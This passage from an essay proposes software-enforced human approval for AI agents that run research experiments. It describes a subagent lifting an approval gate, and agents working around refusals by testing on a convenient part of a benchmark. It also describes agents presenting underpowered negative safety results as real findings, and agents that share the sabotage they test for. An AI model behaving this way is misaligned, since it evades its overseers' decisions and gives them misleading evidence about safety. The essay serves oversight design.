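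The software therefore has to hold the test data, the budgets and the seed list, and release them only after a human approves. Kirgis and colleagues had a gate of this kind, which kept the agent from writing its paper for the first 48 hours. But a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts, could lift it by rating the exploration as sufficient. An agent shouldn't be able to get approval from another agent that it controls. The software also has to enforce refusals, because agents tend to look for another way to finish the task when a user denies permission. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to replace a benchmark might still test on only a convenient part of it.

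Changes made after seeing results deserve attention even when nobody cheats. In the same study, one human reviewer thought the results were clearly a product of "post hoc choices", while Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. Both can be right, because an honest agent that keeps adjusting its experiments in response to their results can still end up with a finding that means little.

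### More automation and higher stakes

People who work on experiments alongside an agent may happen to notice a problem, such as a baseline that looks weak. As agents take over more of the work, people will notice fewer problems by chance, so formal requests for approval will matter more.

The number of approval requests will also grow. At ten minutes each, the five requests in the example take 50 minutes, so a person who supervises 20 such projects a day would need almost 17 hours to read all the requests. The "ask" column therefore has to get shorter as the number of projects grows, and the company can shorten it without removing protection. When people have refused the same kind of request several times, the company can turn the refusal into a rule that software enforces. In the example, that would remove the requests to move trials and to stop early. Where fresh test data is easy to get,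 the scoring program can also open the test set without a person's approval.

When people usually approve a type of change, they may only be doing so out of habit. Before letting agents make such changes without approval, the company should check a random sample of the approved ones on new data. The choice of claim and benchmarks should be the last to stop needing human approval, since it depends on what people want to know.

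How many choices a human should approve also depends on how much harm a wrong result would do. Someone who runs autoresearch overnight to speed up a hobby project can leave every choice to the agent and test the final script in the morning. If the gain isn't real, they have lost one night. A false published claim can send other researchers in the wrong direction for months, so the full table should apply to work meant for publication.

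Safety evidence about an AI model needs stricter rules, partly because the convenient result is often to find no effect. Suppose an agent tests whether a model ever sabotages its task. Tuning the test poorly, doing too few runs and stopping early all make the model look safer. If the model sabotages 1% of runs, the agent has a 37% chance of seeing no sabotage in 100 runs, and about a 5% chance in 300. The agents in the two case studies similarly presented negative results from underpowered experiments as real findings.

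When an experiment tests whether a model will commit sabotage, a human should approve the number of runs and the effort spent on provoking the behaviour, and should see every excluded run. That person should have no stake in the model's release. If the agent running the test is a copy of the model under test, or closely related to it, the agent may share the fault it is looking for, so a human should also approve its definition of sabotage.
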